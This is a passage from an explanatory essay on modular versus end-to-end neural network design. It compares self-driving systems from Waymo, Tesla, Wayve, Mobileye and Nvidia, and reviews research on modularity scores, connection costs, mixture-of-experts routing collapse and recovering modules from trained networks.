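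Researchers kept the named tasks but continued to rearrange them. The old order of perception, prediction and planning was also a design choice. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) calls UniAD a conceptual turning point. According to *Unifying Language-Action Understanding and Generation for Autonomous Driving* (2026), UniAD's successors include ParaDrive, which runs the tasks fully in parallel, and SparseDrive, which forecasts motion and plans at the same time.

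### From cameras to a path in one model

In *EMMA*, Hwang, Xu and colleagues (2024) removed the chain by adapting a small version of Google's Gemini, a language model that also accepts images. The adapted model receives video from the cameras around the car, a route instruction such as "turn left", and the car's recent positions as text. It then writes the car's future positions, also as text. The only training signal it needs for this is where the car actually went, without labelled objects or a detailed map.

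On nuScenes, EMMA's average error was 0.32 metres, slightly better than the network without images. A comparison on Waymo's own data is more informative because it tested EMMA against planners that worked from unusually good object lists. The models that produced those lists used lidar, could look at both past and future frames, and had learned from carefully curated human labels. Five seconds ahead, the best of these planners, Wayformer, was off by 0.628 metres, while EMMA was off by 0.681 when trained on the same driving dataset. EMMA's error fell to 0.610 after further training on Waymo's internal collection of 24 million driving scenarios, and to 0.543 when it also wrote out its reasoning.

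So systems that used an object list were competitive until the end-to-end model had far more data. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the interface, because EMMA also started from the pretrained Gemini model and its rivals did not get the extra driving data. Still, the result fits Sutton's Bitter Lesson.

EMMA can also list objects and draw lanes when prompted. When trained on planning, detection and lane-finding together, it matched or outperformed separate models for each task, which supports Ngo's point about shared faculties. In its written reasoning, EMMA lists the important objects with their coordinates, describes what they are doing and gives a decision such as "keep speed". This reasoning improved planning by 6.7% over the version without it, but a general description of the scene did not help.

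The model's written reasons may be less informative than they appear. Hwang and colleagues found that the quality of the path barely changed whether the model wrote its reasons before or after it. If the path is just as good when written first, it can't depend on the written reasons. They acknowledged that the readable outputs often agree with the driving decision but aren't guaranteed to.

The EMMA paper listed other limits. The model took in at most four frames, could not use lidar or radar, and needed too much computing to run easily in a car. Even a stripped-down version made only three decisions a second. Testing also took a lot of computing, because a simulator for EMMA has to produce realistic camera images, whereas a planner that works from object lists can be tested with simulated lists.

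### What the companies use now

EMMA remained a research prototype, but Waymo adopted end-to-end training for its fleet, as Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* points out. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model with a few large parts. One encoder combines camera, lidar and radar data for quick reactions. A slower vision-language model interprets rare scenes, such as a burning vehicle ahead when the lane is clear. A decoder uses the outputs of both to produce the car's path. The parts pass learned vectors to one another, and training adjusts all the parts together.

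The same model also produces an explicit list of objects, their attributes and a map of the lanes. Waymo uses these outputs to check the system on the road, run simulations efficiently and grade the driving. A separate layer in the car checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws and blocks any that violate them. Srikanth Thirumalai, who leads Waymo's onboard software, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that Waymo does this because even the best models hallucinate and a car on the road can't be refreshed like a web page.

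Tesla relies on cameras and a single end-to-end network. According to Fortune (2025), the network replaced hand-written driving code for city streets in 2024 and for highways that September. In October 2025 Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, argued against separate perception, prediction and planning. Briefly's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* quotes him as saying that training signals flow "all the way from controls to sensor inputs". His examples include whether to drive around a puddle and whether an animal means to cross the road, judgements that are hard to write as rules or fit into an object list. Teslarati reports that Tesla inspects and tests the network by reconstructing three-dimensional scenes from its inputs and running it in a learned simulator.

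Wayve, a London company that supplies carmakers, also trains end-to-end but supports several kinds of sensor. TimesLIVE's *The startup teaching cars to drive like humans, not computers* (2026) reports that Wayve's system produces a "safety map" of the traffic around the car and identifies safe paths through it. Nissan, a customer, was still assessing that approach to safety in July 2026.

Mobileye, which sells driver-assistance systems, defends a more divided design. Its *Compound AI* describes a system that coordinates several specialised models, each suited to one sub-task. According to Gasgoo's *C Talk*, end-to-end learning can be one of several parallel paths, but Mobileye considers it insufficient alone because the company wants subsystems with different sensors and algorithms. In January 2026, Mobileye announced a slower reasoning layer above the layer that makes safety-critical decisions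 (Schwiger, 2026, *Mobileye Develops a “Social Intelligence” Layer for Autonomous Driving Systems*).

Nvidia combines both designs in its software for the Mercedes-Benz CLA, where an end-to-end system does the core driving and a classical system runs in parallel as a safeguard. Its newer Alpamayo models produce a path for the next 6.4 seconds, a written explanation and a short label such as "yield" or "change lanes", which a conventional planner can use. The published models run in data centres and are used to train smaller ones. Nvidia (2026) expected the first production cars with those smaller models around late 2026 or early 2027.

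Most of these designs pass rich learned vectors from sensors to steering and produce readable outputs on the side. A concept bottleneck, by contrast, forces a network's decision through named concepts. In most of these designs, the half-hidden pedestrian can influence the path without appearing on the object list, so the list may poorly explain why the car slowed down. In Alpamayo, the part that produces the path works from the model's internal state, and Nvidia had to train specifically for agreement between the written reasons and the actions, which raised its measure of agreement by 37%.

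Checks that rely on readable outputs can also miss whatever those outputs leave out. If a checking layer gets its objects from the same encoder as the driving model, both can miss a pedestrian that the encoder fails to detect. A parallel system with its own perception, as in Nvidia's design, is more likely to catch the error, unless the two systems fail in the same scenes. Waymo calls its checking layer independent, but the protection it gives depends on what information it shares with the driving model.

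### Rare events and crash records

Both sides use rare events to support their case. Mobileye slides from 2024 divide a learning system's error into approximation error, which arises when the system can't represent reality in full, and generalisation error, which arises when it fits its training examples too closely. Built-in abstractions such as sensing, planning and acting raise approximation error and can lower generalisation error. More data also lowers generalisation error, without human help, so the case for built-in structure should weaken as fleets grow, though least for events that even a large fleet seldom records.

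Wayve's engineers draw the opposite conclusion. Vijay Badrinarayanan, the company's vice-president of AI, told Reuters that pre-programmed safety logic becomes "brittle" in situations its programmers didn't foresee, while human drivers stay safe by becoming cautious. A rule against hitting detected objects doesn't protect a pedestrian the system fails to detect. But a network has to learn when to be cautious, and driving smoothly in ordinary conditions is weak evidence that it has.

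Crash records don't settle which architecture is safer, because the fleets differ in too many other ways. Waymo reports less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers where it operates, but its cars also have lidar, radar and detailed maps, and they drive in chosen cities. Ziady (2026), in *Uber and Wayve team up to launch driverless cars in London this summer*, mentions a CNN investigation that found Waymo cars running red lights and driving into oncoming traffic, but it is unclear from those incidents whether the architecture was at fault. Wayve's public rides in London began in September 2026 under human supervision, so a low crash rate there would be partly due to the supervisors.

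Even comparisons within one company can mislead. Elon Musk praised a sharp improvement in how far Teslas drove between interventions, but Fortune found that the older figures included software from before the switch to end-to-end highway driving. Counted only from the switch, the highway figures improved much more steadily. To isolate the architecture's effect, a company would have to run two versions of the same car on the same streets, with the same sensors and training data, and change only what passes from perception to planning.

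## Do trained networks divide into modules on their own?

Even in the driving systems with human-designed parts, training determines how each part works inside. If training also divides a network into modules on its own, people could look for the boundaries afterwards instead of choosing them in advance. Researchers have tested whether this happens by examining how a network is wired and what its parts do, and the two kinds of test often give conflicting results for the same network.

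### Counting links

The usual structural score, called Q, treats a network as a set of nodes joined by links. It compares the share of links that fall inside groups with the share that chance would produce if every node kept its number of links:

Q = Σ<sub>c</sub> [ L<sub>c</sub>/m − (d<sub>c</sub>/2m)² ],

where L<sub>c</sub> is the number of links inside group c, m is the number of links in the whole network, and d<sub>c</sub> is the sum of the degrees of the group's nodes. A node's degree is the number of links attached to it.

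Two triangles joined by a single link have seven links in total. Each triangle contains three of them, and its nodes have degrees of 2, 2 and 3, which add up to 7. With each triangle as its own group, each contributes 3/7 − (7/14)² ≈ 0.18 to the modularity score Q, so Q is about 0.36. Moving one of the two nodes on the joining link into the other group lowers Q to about 0.12, and treating all six nodes as one group gives exactly 0.

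Researchers normally report the highest Q they can find for any division, so a sparse network can have a high Q without having a real boundary. For example, every node in a plain ring of twelve is connected in the same way, but cutting the ring into three arcs of four gives a Q of 0.42. The score therefore means little without a comparison to the scores of similar networks.

Researchers also have to represent a neural network as a graph before they can compute Q, usually by treating the size of each weight as the strength of a link. This can mislead, because two strong connections whose effects always cancel out look like a close tie between two groups even though no net signal passes between them.

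### What responds and what breaks

Functional measures ignore the wiring. The simplest ones record which units respond during which task. Saha and colleagues, for example, used a score that compares how much a neuron's activity varies in task A and in task B:

(Var<sub>A</sub> − Var<sub>B</sub>) / (Var<sub>A</sub> + Var<sub>B</sub>).

The measure is 1 if a neuron's activity varies only in task A, −1 if it varies only in task B, and 0 if it varies equally in both.

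A stricter test is to remove part of what a network has learned and measure which abilities suffer. Neuroscientists look for a double dissociation, in which damage to one part impairs one ability and spares another, while damage to a different part does the reverse. Saha and colleagues trained ten small networks to judge either the motion or the colour of a noisy display, depending on a cue. The intact networks were right about 87% of the time on both. When the researchers removed a set of activity patterns linked to motion, accuracy fell to 51% on motion, close to guessing, but only to 84% on colour. Removing the patterns linked to colour reduced accuracy to 56% on colour and 85% on motion.

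In the same networks, one direction of activity predicted the motion signal well and another predicted the colour signal, but removing either one changed accuracy by less than half a percent. These directions carried information that the networks didn't depend on, so measuring responses alone would have misidentified the parts the networks relied on.

A network's structure may not match its functions, because the network doesn't have to give each quantity its own neuron. For example, a network that needs two unrelated numbers, a and b, might store a + b in one neuron and a − b in another. Both neurons connect to everything that involves a or b, so a graph shows one tangled group, and switching off either neuron damages both numbers. But the two functions are still separate in combinations of the neurons, since half the sum of the neurons' values is a and half the difference is b. Conversely,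 some clear clusters in the wiring have no distinct function.

### Goals that change and connections that cost

Much of the early evidence comes from simulated evolution, in which a program copies the better networks with random changes, generation after generation. *Evolution of Modularity* describes the puzzle that living things are modular but the networks these programs produce usually aren't. Biologists can turn a fly's antennae into legs by manipulating specific genes, which would be impossible if every gene affected everything.

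In *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs* (2005), Kashtan and Alon proposed that changing goals account for the difference. In one experiment, small networks received input from an artificial retina of eight pixels, four on each side, and certain patterns on each side counted as objects. When the goal was always to report whether there was an object on the left and on the right, the networks that evolved were tangled. When the goal kept switching between "left and right" and "left or right", the networks developed a separate detector for each side and a small final part that combined the results. Both goals require checking each side for an object, so a switch of goal required changes only in the final part. Kashtan and Alon suggested that the switching guides a population towards networks that need only small changes to solve either goal well. In *An Analytically Solvable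 Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (2009), Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues offered a simpler model that they could solve mathematically, in which changing goals of this kind also speed up evolution.

The effect seems to depend on the details of the setup. The simulated gene networks in *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* (2015) also had alternating targets, but their modularity didn't rise under any combination of settings, even in a variant where only half of the target took part. The neural-network version of the retina experiment has also been hard to reproduce with a simpler way of choosing parents. A possible reason is that repeating the same switch between targets rewards any network that can handle it, including a non-modular one that happens to need few changes.

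*Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity* (Espinosa-Soto and Wagner, 2010) proposes an explanation for modularity that doesn't require fluctuating goals. The same genes often have to produce a new pattern of activity in one part of the body while preserving an old pattern in another, and modules stop the two from interfering with each other. A neural network that learns several tasks with one set of weights faces a similar problem.

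Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, kept the goal fixed and tested the effect of penalising connections. They used the same eight-pixel retina and evolved populations of 1,000 networks for 25,000 generations, 50 times in each condition. One condition selected only for correct answers, while the other also favoured a smaller sum of squared connection lengths, though it applied this criterion only a quarter of the time. To measure adaptation, they took networks with a perfect score on one goal and switched them to another.

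| Median result, unless stated otherwise | Correct answers only | Correct answers and cheap connections |
|---|---|---|
| Q | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Runs with left and right inputs in different groups | 0% | 56% |
| Share of answers correct | 98% | 100% |
| Generations to adapt from "and" to "or" | 65 | 3 |
| Generations to adapt from "or" to "and" | 222.5 | 12 |

The difference in Q would be weak evidence alone. Penalizing connections leaves fewer of them, and Clune and colleagues found that networks that incur a low penalty tend to score higher even when generated at random. The split between left and right is more convincing because it matches the known structure of the task. Removing connections was also not enough to produce modules, since none appeared when mutations removed connections ten times as often as they added them but selection did not penalize connections.

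Penalizing connections also raised Q on the task of reporting whether any four pixels were on, which has no natural halves. The increase was smaller, but it means that the penalty can produce some modular structure that the problem doesn't require. Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues (2015), in *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy*, found that the penalty also leads networks to arrange their modules in a hierarchy. Without it, hierarchy didn't evolve even on hierarchical tasks.

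The most useful result for ordinary training comes from Clune and colleagues, who mapped the best network they could find at each combination of connection cost and modularity. Networks with perfect scores appeared all over the map, including where modularity was lowest, so selecting for right answers alone gave modular networks no advantage.

### The first searches inside trained networks

Gradient descent might behave differently from simulated evolution. In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) treated neurons as nodes and the sizes of weights as link strengths, then looked for the division with the weakest ties between groups. Their score divides the strength of the links leaving each group by the total of its nodes' degrees, then adds the results. A lower score is better, and the two triangles would get 1/7 + 1/7 ≈ 0.29.

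Trained networks were typically easier to divide than untrained ones, and often easier than random networks with the same distribution of weights. An earlier version of the work found a much stronger effect with dropout, a training method that switches off randomly chosen neurons at each step. These results surprised people who thought trained weights had no structure. However, finding a cluster of weights isn't enough to determine what it does.

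In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) looked for groups of weights that serve particular functions. They froze a trained network and then trained a mask, a set of on-off switches for the weights, to keep only those needed for a chosen sub-task. The networks often had weights that mattered for one function and not for others, but they did not reuse those weights when the same function was needed elsewhere. A network that had to add two separate pairs of numbers learned addition twice, in largely different weights. An engineer would have written one addition module and called it twice, and much of the practical value of modules in software comes from this kind of reuse.

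Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023) brought connection costs to gradient descent with Brain-Inspired Modular Training, which they presented in *Seeing is Believing*. The method gives every neuron a position in space and adds a penalty to the loss, the error score that training reduces:

λ Σ d<sub>ij</sub> |w<sub>ij</sub>|,

where d<sub>ij</sub> is the distance between neurons i and j, w<sub>ij</sub> is the weight that connects them, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The program also swaps neurons within a layer when that shortens the connections. On small problems built from independent formulas, the trained networks separated into pieces that people could see in a drawing of the wiring. People chose the geometry and the penalty, and training chose the boundaries.

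### Noise makes mixing expensive

In *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025), Qian, Liang and Fiete produced modules without using distances between neurons. They trained a network with three hidden layers of 32 neurons to compute four random functions, each depending on only one of four inputs. An ideal network would have four separate channels. Ordinary training produced accurate but thoroughly mixed networks, and adding the same amount of random noise to every neuron did not change that. When the noise grew with a neuron's activity, as it roughly does in the brain, the channels separated.

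A mixed network can be accurate only because its unwanted signals cancel. For example, the first output might receive a signal from the second input along two routes, with opposite signs. Noise disturbs each route differently, so the signals no longer cancel and the output has an error. A network with separate channels has no such signals to cancel. Too much noise, however, makes the learned functions inaccurate.

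The researchers therefore derived a penalty that has the same effect without randomness. It adds up, over all connections,

w<sub>ij</sub>² h<sub>j</sub>²,

where h<sub>j</sub> is the activity of the neuron that sends the signal and w<sub>ij</sub> is the weight of the connection. The more common penalty on squared weights alone did not produce modules. Blending the signals of two neurons by a rotation leaves the sum of squared weights unchanged, so that penalty doesn't make mixing any more costly. Dropout did work, because the disturbance from switching off a neuron grows with the neuron's activity. This may help to explain the earlier finding by Filan and colleagues.

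The penalty also showed where the task required mixing. When the target functions required blending two inputs, the network blended them in its first layer and kept four channels after that. When the task required blending two finished outputs, the network blended them only in its last layer.

But finding the modules took a lot of data. To learn that an output does not depend on an input, a network needs examples that are close together but differ in that input, and each added input enlarges the space those examples must cover. If learning one function takes about m examples, discovering D separate functions takes on the order of D × m<sup>D</sup>. With m = 10 and four functions, that is about 40,000 examples, compared with about 10 for a learner that already has the right division.

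The paper's result on generalisation comes from networks that people had divided beforehand. The target was a bell-shaped function of two inputs, and the training examples covered only two opposite quadrants of the plane. Networks with a separate path for each input were about as accurate in the two unseen quadrants as in the others, while fully connected networks did much worse there. In other runs, about two or three of every twenty divided networks learned a different function that fitted the training quadrants but failed elsewhere. All these networks used an ordinary weight penalty rather than the new one, so the result supports well-placed boundaries drawn by people more than learned ones. The benefit of the new penalty was better resistance to noise, which appeared only once there was enough data for the modules to form.

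### Taking a finished classifier apart

These networks were tiny, but Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, tried to divide larger trained classifiers into one smaller network per class. Like Csordás and colleagues, they froze the weights and trained a mask for each part, but their masks keep or drop whole neurons or channels. They then combine the parts' outputs by voting and predict the class with the highest score.

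Average accuracy is a lenient test of such a division, because most inputs are easy. Lee and colleagues instead checked the 20% of inputs on which the original network came closest to choosing another class. The divided network could disagree with the original on at most 10% of these. Each part also had to drop at least 30% of the units, and any two parts could share at most 50% of the units that either used.

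They tested a small version of BERT, a language model from Google, on sorting encyclopedia entries into 14 classes and news stories into four.

| Task and way of making the parts | Disagreement on close calls | Largest overlap | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia entries, learned masks | 5.2% | 36% | Yes |
| News stories, learned masks | 21.3% | 40% | No |
| Encyclopedia entries, masks that start from the largest weights | 12.7% | 92% | No |
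| Encyclopedia entries, a standard method that deletes single weights | 1.0% | 99% | No |

The last row shows why the overlap test is necessary. Its fourteen parts reproduced the original almost perfectly, but they were nearly the same network. Two image networks, ResNet-34 and DeiT, failed in every configuration on pictures of ten kinds of object, because their decisions stayed intact only when the parts shared nearly everything.

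The abstract concludes that language models largely survive decomposition and vision models frequently don't. One pass in two language tasks is thin support for the claim about language models, and even that pass is weak. Each part in the successful case kept half of the units, and two halves chosen at random would overlap by about a third on the same measure, so the observed overlap of 36% is close to chance. Parts that share this much are some way from being modules that depend mostly on their own units. The failures are also inconclusive, because the same language model passed or failed depending on where the masks started. A better search might divide a network that this one could not.

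### Modules at an angle to the neurons

The masks that Lee and colleagues used can only keep or drop whole units, so they would miss two functions stored as a + b and a − b. Saha and colleagues investigated this possibility by testing for modules at three levels. The strictest requires separate neurons for each function. The next allows a rotation, which describes the network's internal state along new axes without stretching it. The loosest allows any reversible linear map that keeps the distortion of distances within limits.

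They measured the double dissociation each division produced by subtracting the larger of the two unintended losses in accuracy from the smaller of the two intended ones, counting negative results as zero. One pair of tasks, pointing away from a stimulus and reporting which of two stimuli was stronger, had nothing in common. In networks whose neurons used softplus, a response that keeps rising with its input, separate neurons already gave a score of 0.59. In networks with tanh neurons, whose response flattens at both ends, separate neurons gave no dissociation, but a rotation alone reached 0.37, compared with 0.47 for the linear map. Qian, Liang and Fiete also found that tanh weakened the modules in their networks' wiring, so the choice of neuron seems to affect whether modules line up with individual units.

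A linear map with enough freedom might create a division that isn't there, but several checks count against this. In the ten networks that judged motion and colour, the fitted maps scored 0.26 on average, compared with 0.01 for maps fitted to shuffled answers and 0.001 for random maps with the same amount of distortion. Comparing two stimuli at once and comparing them after a delay share most of their computation, so the method should not separate them, and no setting did so by more than 0.05. In Simon's terms, the networks divided only where the tasks were nearly decomposable.

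Even then, some of the computation was shared or duplicated, so no boundary between two modules could assign it to just one of them. Removing what was left after extracting the motion and colour patterns lowered accuracy on both judgements from 87% to about 72%.

Saha and colleagues extended the idea to pretrained models, looking for separate patterns for the content and artistic style of images, and for the grammar and meaning of sentences. They checked whether an image's nearest neighbours in the "style" part shared its style, and likewise for the other parts, but didn't test the effect of removing any part. In one image model, Swin-Base, neighbours in the style part shared the image's style 16 times as often as neighbours in the content part when both parts were taken after a linear map, but only 1.1 times as often when each part consisted of single neurons. The language models, with up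 to 1.5 billion parameters, showed a similar pattern. This shows that the two kinds of information can be separated, but not that the models use them separately.

The ResNet family did not separate style and content well, and it also failed Lee and colleagues' test. Other image networks may have failed that test because their modules are spread across neurons. Nobody yet knows how much of the disagreement between the two studies this explains, because they looked for different functions.

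### Does the loss reward a module?

Some researchers suspect that ordinary training favours modules even without a penalty that encourages them. If a problem splits into independent parts, ten small networks should be easier to train than one large one, because each small network has far fewer combinations of weights to search. In a large network without modules, a change that improves one function tends to disturb others, and the number of possible interactions grows quickly with size. On this view, training makes faster progress in regions where many of those interactions are close to zero, and larger networks should end up more modular than small ones.

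The objection is that the loss scores only the final output. Suppose a network has to add two handwritten digits, a 3 and a 5. One part correctly reads the 3, but the other reads the 5 as a 1. The output is 4 when it should be 8, and the squared error is

(3 + 1 − 8)² = 16.

The slope of this error is −8 with respect to either reading, so gradient descent raises both by the same amount. This makes the first part's correct reading wrong, because the loss doesn't measure each part's accuracy separately.

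The damage is smaller over many examples, because the digit 3 also appears next to digits that the second part reads too high. If the second part's errors average out to zero across these pairings, so do the unwanted pushes on the first part, and what remains depends on the first part's own mistakes. This requires the two digits to vary independently in the data. If 3 nearly always appears beside 5, one part can learn to make up for the other's mistakes, and the parts no longer have separate jobs.

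Even with ideal data, a modular network and a tangled one have the same loss if their outputs are the same. Any advantage for modules must therefore come from how training reaches a solution, and the small-scale evidence for such an advantage is weak. Networks evolved only for correct answers stayed tangled on the retina task, and ordinary gradient descent mixed four unrelated functions. The results from Filan and colleagues and from Saha and colleagues fit the hypothesis better, but a trained network can keep unrelated tasks in separate patterns simply because it has enough capacity. A more direct test would be to train networks of several sizes on one divisible task and look for modules across combinations of neurons as well as in the wiring.

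Developers can also avoid the problem by scoring each part on its own output. In the digit example, they would add a target for each reading as well as one for the sum, much as Hu and colleagues gave each module in UniAD its own labels. This requires people to decide beforehand what the parts are.

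## Can training find the right division when one is known to exist?

When a trained network has no modules, it is often unclear whether training missed the right division or the task never had one. Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (*Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, 2022) avoided this problem by writing the rules that generated their tasks. They could then give one system the correct division, leave other systems to learn it, and measure the difference. The networks were small and the study is four years old, but later work still addresses the gap they found.

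### One module for each rule

Each example in these tasks has an input x, a label c that indicates which rule applies, and a correct output y. To illustrate, Mittal and colleagues used the pair (1, 2) and two rules, addition and multiplication. The right output is 3 if the label indicates addition and 2 if it indicates multiplication. Their modular systems had as many modules as there were rules. As in other networks with a router, the output was a weighted sum,

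y = Σ<sub>m</sub> p<sub>m</sub> y<sub>m</sub>,

where the weights p<sub>m</sub> of the modules' outputs y<sub>m</sub> add up to one.

Suppose one module has learned to add and the other to multiply, so that their outputs for (1, 2) are 3 and 2. If the label indicates addition, weights of 1 and 0 give the correct answer. Weights of 0.5 and 0.5 give 2.5, which is wrong under both rules. But a correct answer doesn't prove that the modules have specialized, because equal weights on outputs of 4 and 2 also give 3.

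The researchers compared four systems with roughly the same number of adjustable weights.

| System | What sets the weights p<sub>m</sub> | What training has to find |
|---|---|---|
| Monolithic | Nothing, since one network receives x and c | The rules, in any form |
| Modular, free router | A score that each module computes from x and c | The rules, which module takes which, and that only c matters for the choice |
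| Modular, label-only router | A router that receives only c | The rules, and which module takes which |
| Modular, assignment given | The researchers, who match each module to one rule | The rules |

With enough capacity, the monolithic network can compute anything the other three can. Any advantage from being given the assignment therefore comes from what training finds, not from what the networks can represent.

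### Twenty thousand models

The actual experiments used rules simpler than multiplication. For ordinary networks, each rule was a different weighted sum of two numbers, y = α<sub>c</sub>x<sub>1</sub> + β<sub>c</sub>x<sub>2</sub>. The researchers used other tasks for networks that use attention or process a sequence step by step. They varied the number of rules from 2 to 32, tried five network sizes, and repeated each setting with five random sets of rules and five random starts. In total they trained about 20,000 models.

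The system with the given assignment did best in most comparisons and also learned faster. Modular systems with a learned router generally beat monolithic ones, but often only slightly. With few rules, the monolithic networks did about as well and sometimes better. As the number of rules grew, good specialization became more valuable, and the learned routers fell further short of it.

Mittal and colleagues measured module collapse and poor specialization separately. One of their collapse scores is

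1 − R × (share of the work done by the least used module),

where R is the number of rules, all equally common. With four modules, the score is 0 if each does a quarter of the work and 1 if any module is idle. To measure specialization, they checked how close the system came to a one-to-one pairing of rules and modules. A router that chooses at random uses every module equally, so it shows no collapse, but it doesn't specialize either. The learned routers specialized better than a random one and collapsed more, and both problems grew with the number of rules.

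The label-only router did somewhat better than the free one. But it only had to pair each label with a module, and it often failed to do so cleanly.

These comparisons used unlimited fresh data, and the researchers did not tune the training settings for each system. Tuning them might narrow the gap. The gap might be wider with limited data, since Qian, Liang and Fiete found that discovering a division takes far more examples than learning with the division already in place.

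### How early winners take over

The main cause of collapse was already known. *Routing Networks and the Challenges of Modular and Compositional Computation* (Rosenbaum, Cases and colleagues, 2019) explained how a small early advantage can decide which modules a network uses. This explanation also applies to the arithmetic example. Suppose only the router sees the label, and module A's output for (1, 2) starts at 1.5 while module B's starts at 0.

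1. A's output is closer to both targets, 3 and 2, so the router sends it the addition and the multiplication examples.
2. Only A receives training. The addition examples pull its output towards 3 and the multiplication examples pull it towards 2, so it settles at 2.5.
3. A is now wrong by 0.5 under either rule. B has learned nothing and is still wrong by 3 or 2, so the router has even more reason to choose A.

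Both errors would fall to zero if B took over multiplication. But the router would first have to keep sending multiplication examples to B while A still handled them better. Choosing the better module at each step therefore leads to a poor result.

In Mittal and colleagues' systems, the modules receive the label too, so a dominant module can learn several rules properly. The final output may then be accurate even though other modules go unused. As with the two handwritten digits, a loss that scores only the final output doesn't penalize a bad division of labour.

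Even when no module takes a clear early lead, the router has no basis for choosing between modules until they have specialized, and they can't specialize until the router sends them different inputs. Rosenbaum and colleagues found that some networks never got past this stage and performed no better than chance. *On the Specialization of Neural Modules*, a theoretical study of linear networks, also stresses that building a network from modules does not guarantee that they will specialize.

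A free router can also divide the work by something irrelevant. If module A starts out better on large numbers, the router may learn to send large numbers to A and small ones to B. Each module then has to learn both rules over half the range. Examples such as the pair (2, 2) don't help to correct this, because addition and multiplication both give 4 and the error is the same whichever module handles which rule. The label-only router cannot divide the work by size, which may be why it collapsed less.

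### Remedies and their side effects

Rosenbaum and colleagues reviewed several remedies, and each has a cost or a condition.

| Remedy | How it helps | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Slow the router's learning at first | Modules have time to become different | It works in some settings and fails in others |
| Try modules that look worse | Neglected modules receive training | Modules also train on examples that don't suit them, which can undo what they have learned |
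| Reward varied use of modules | Fewer modules stay idle | Varied use does not ensure useful specialization |
| Train on simple or similar examples first | Early routing choices are easier | People need a sensible way to order the data |
| Give the router task labels | It has far fewer cases to tell apart | People have to know what the tasks are |

Developers of large language models commonly use load balancing, a penalty that discourages uneven use of experts.

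A router with too much freedom can also overfit, fitting noise in the training examples instead of the underlying pattern. Rosenbaum and colleagues gave the example of three modules that multiply a number by 3, 0.1 or 0.8. A router that can chain up to three of them has 19 different slopes available. If the data are noisy points around one straight line, the router can give each small cluster of points its own slope, so the network fits the training points closely but does badly on new ones. Encouraging the router to use more modules therefore doesn't always help, because too much flexibility tends to produce overfitting, just as too little tends to produce collapse.

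Task labels made a large difference in the researchers' own tests. The tests used photographs of 100 kinds of object, sorted into 20 broader groups of five, and the network had to pick the right kind from within a group. Routers that worked from the image scored about 30% below those that received the group label, even in simplified designs that made training more stable. Some did worse than a network without routing. The researchers had not searched extensively for good settings, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but its direction matches later results from Mittal and colleagues.

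Training the router separately from the modules can also help. *Mixture of Experts Provably Detect and Learn the Latent Cluster Structure* (2025) outlines a proof that, under certain conditions, a mixture of experts can find hidden groups in its data. At the start, some neurons happen to match one task better than others do, and early training strengthens that match. Such chance advantages can cause collapse, but in this procedure they help the router learn to send each group to the matching experts. The experts then start again from scratch, and each trains without interference from the other groups.

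### Competition without a separate router

Rossigneux and Haroun (2026), in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, removed the separate router. They divided one layer of an image classifier into groups of neurons and, for each image, kept only the group with the strongest total activity. A softer version of the same competition turns the groups' activity into probabilities q(x) for each image x. Training then minimizes the usual classification error plus a multiple of

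average of H(q(x)) − H(q̄),

where q̄ is the average of the probabilities over a batch of images. H is entropy, a measure of how evenly probabilities are spread. It is 0 when one group has all the probability and about 0.69 when two groups have half each. With two images and two groups, the possibilities include these:

| Choice of group | Average H(q(x)) | H(q̄) | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each image split equally between the groups | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
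| Both images sent to the first group | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One image sent to each group | 0 | 0.69 | −0.69 |

Indecision and collapse therefore receive equally high penalties, and the penalty is lowest when each choice is definite and every group is used. The penalty does not use the images' class labels, although the classification error does.

In most experiments the groups also competed for neurons, so one group could grow only if others shrank. On 100 classes of photographs with four groups, the method reached 57.84% accuracy, against 58.77% for an ordinary network. The mutual information between group and class, which measures how much knowing one reveals about the other, rose from 0.036 to 0.649, where the maximum for four groups is about 1.39. Related classes tended to share a group. As the number of groups grew, the method lost less accuracy than a learned router with load balancing. With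 16 groups, it scored 56.8% and the learned router 51.0%. Groups of a fixed, equal size still scored 55.8%, so the competition for neurons explains little of that lead.

Rossigneux and Haroun also switched off each group. In the layer they studied most, this lowered accuracy by 22.4 points on the classes that mainly used that group and by 11.4 points on the others, a gap of 11.0. But arbitrary groups in the ordinary network had a gap of 10.6, so this test is weak evidence of specialization in that layer. The evidence is stronger one layer later, where the gap was 18.2, compared with 6.8 for arbitrary groups in the ordinary network.

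The classifier's modules became clearer but its accuracy barely improved, whereas good specialization clearly improved performance on the tasks that Mittal and colleagues built. This may be because photographs don't come from a few separate rules, so sharing computation between classes is often useful. Forcing a choice of group in an earlier layer lowered accuracy from 58.8% to 57.2%, perhaps because the features there are still useful to most classes. The penalty also favours equal use of the groups. That is reasonable for Mittal and colleagues' rules, which are equally common, but in other tasks it could split a frequent sub-task or merge rare ones. Rossigneux and Haroun tested mostly small networks, with modules in at most three layers.

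### When the data reveal the modules

Even perfect training can't find a division that can't be inferred from the data. In *Discovering Modular Solutions That Generalize Compositionally*, Schug and colleagues studied this with a "teacher" network whose modules they had chosen. They showed that, under certain conditions, another network can recover those modules from the teacher's behaviour, up to a linear transformation, without training on all of the exponentially many module combinations.

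Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, asked a similar question about language models that write out their reasoning. They distinguished skills, such as adding or substituting, from routing mechanisms, which decide what earlier results each step uses. They proved that the full range of written solutions determines these modules and how they connect, apart from their names, if several conditions hold. Two of the main ones are that:

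- each choice leaves a recognizable trace. From 2(x + 3) = 14, for example, the next line is x + 3 = 7 if the solver divides first and 2x + 6 = 14 if the solver expands the bracket.
- no two modules have exactly the same connections, because nothing would then tell them apart.

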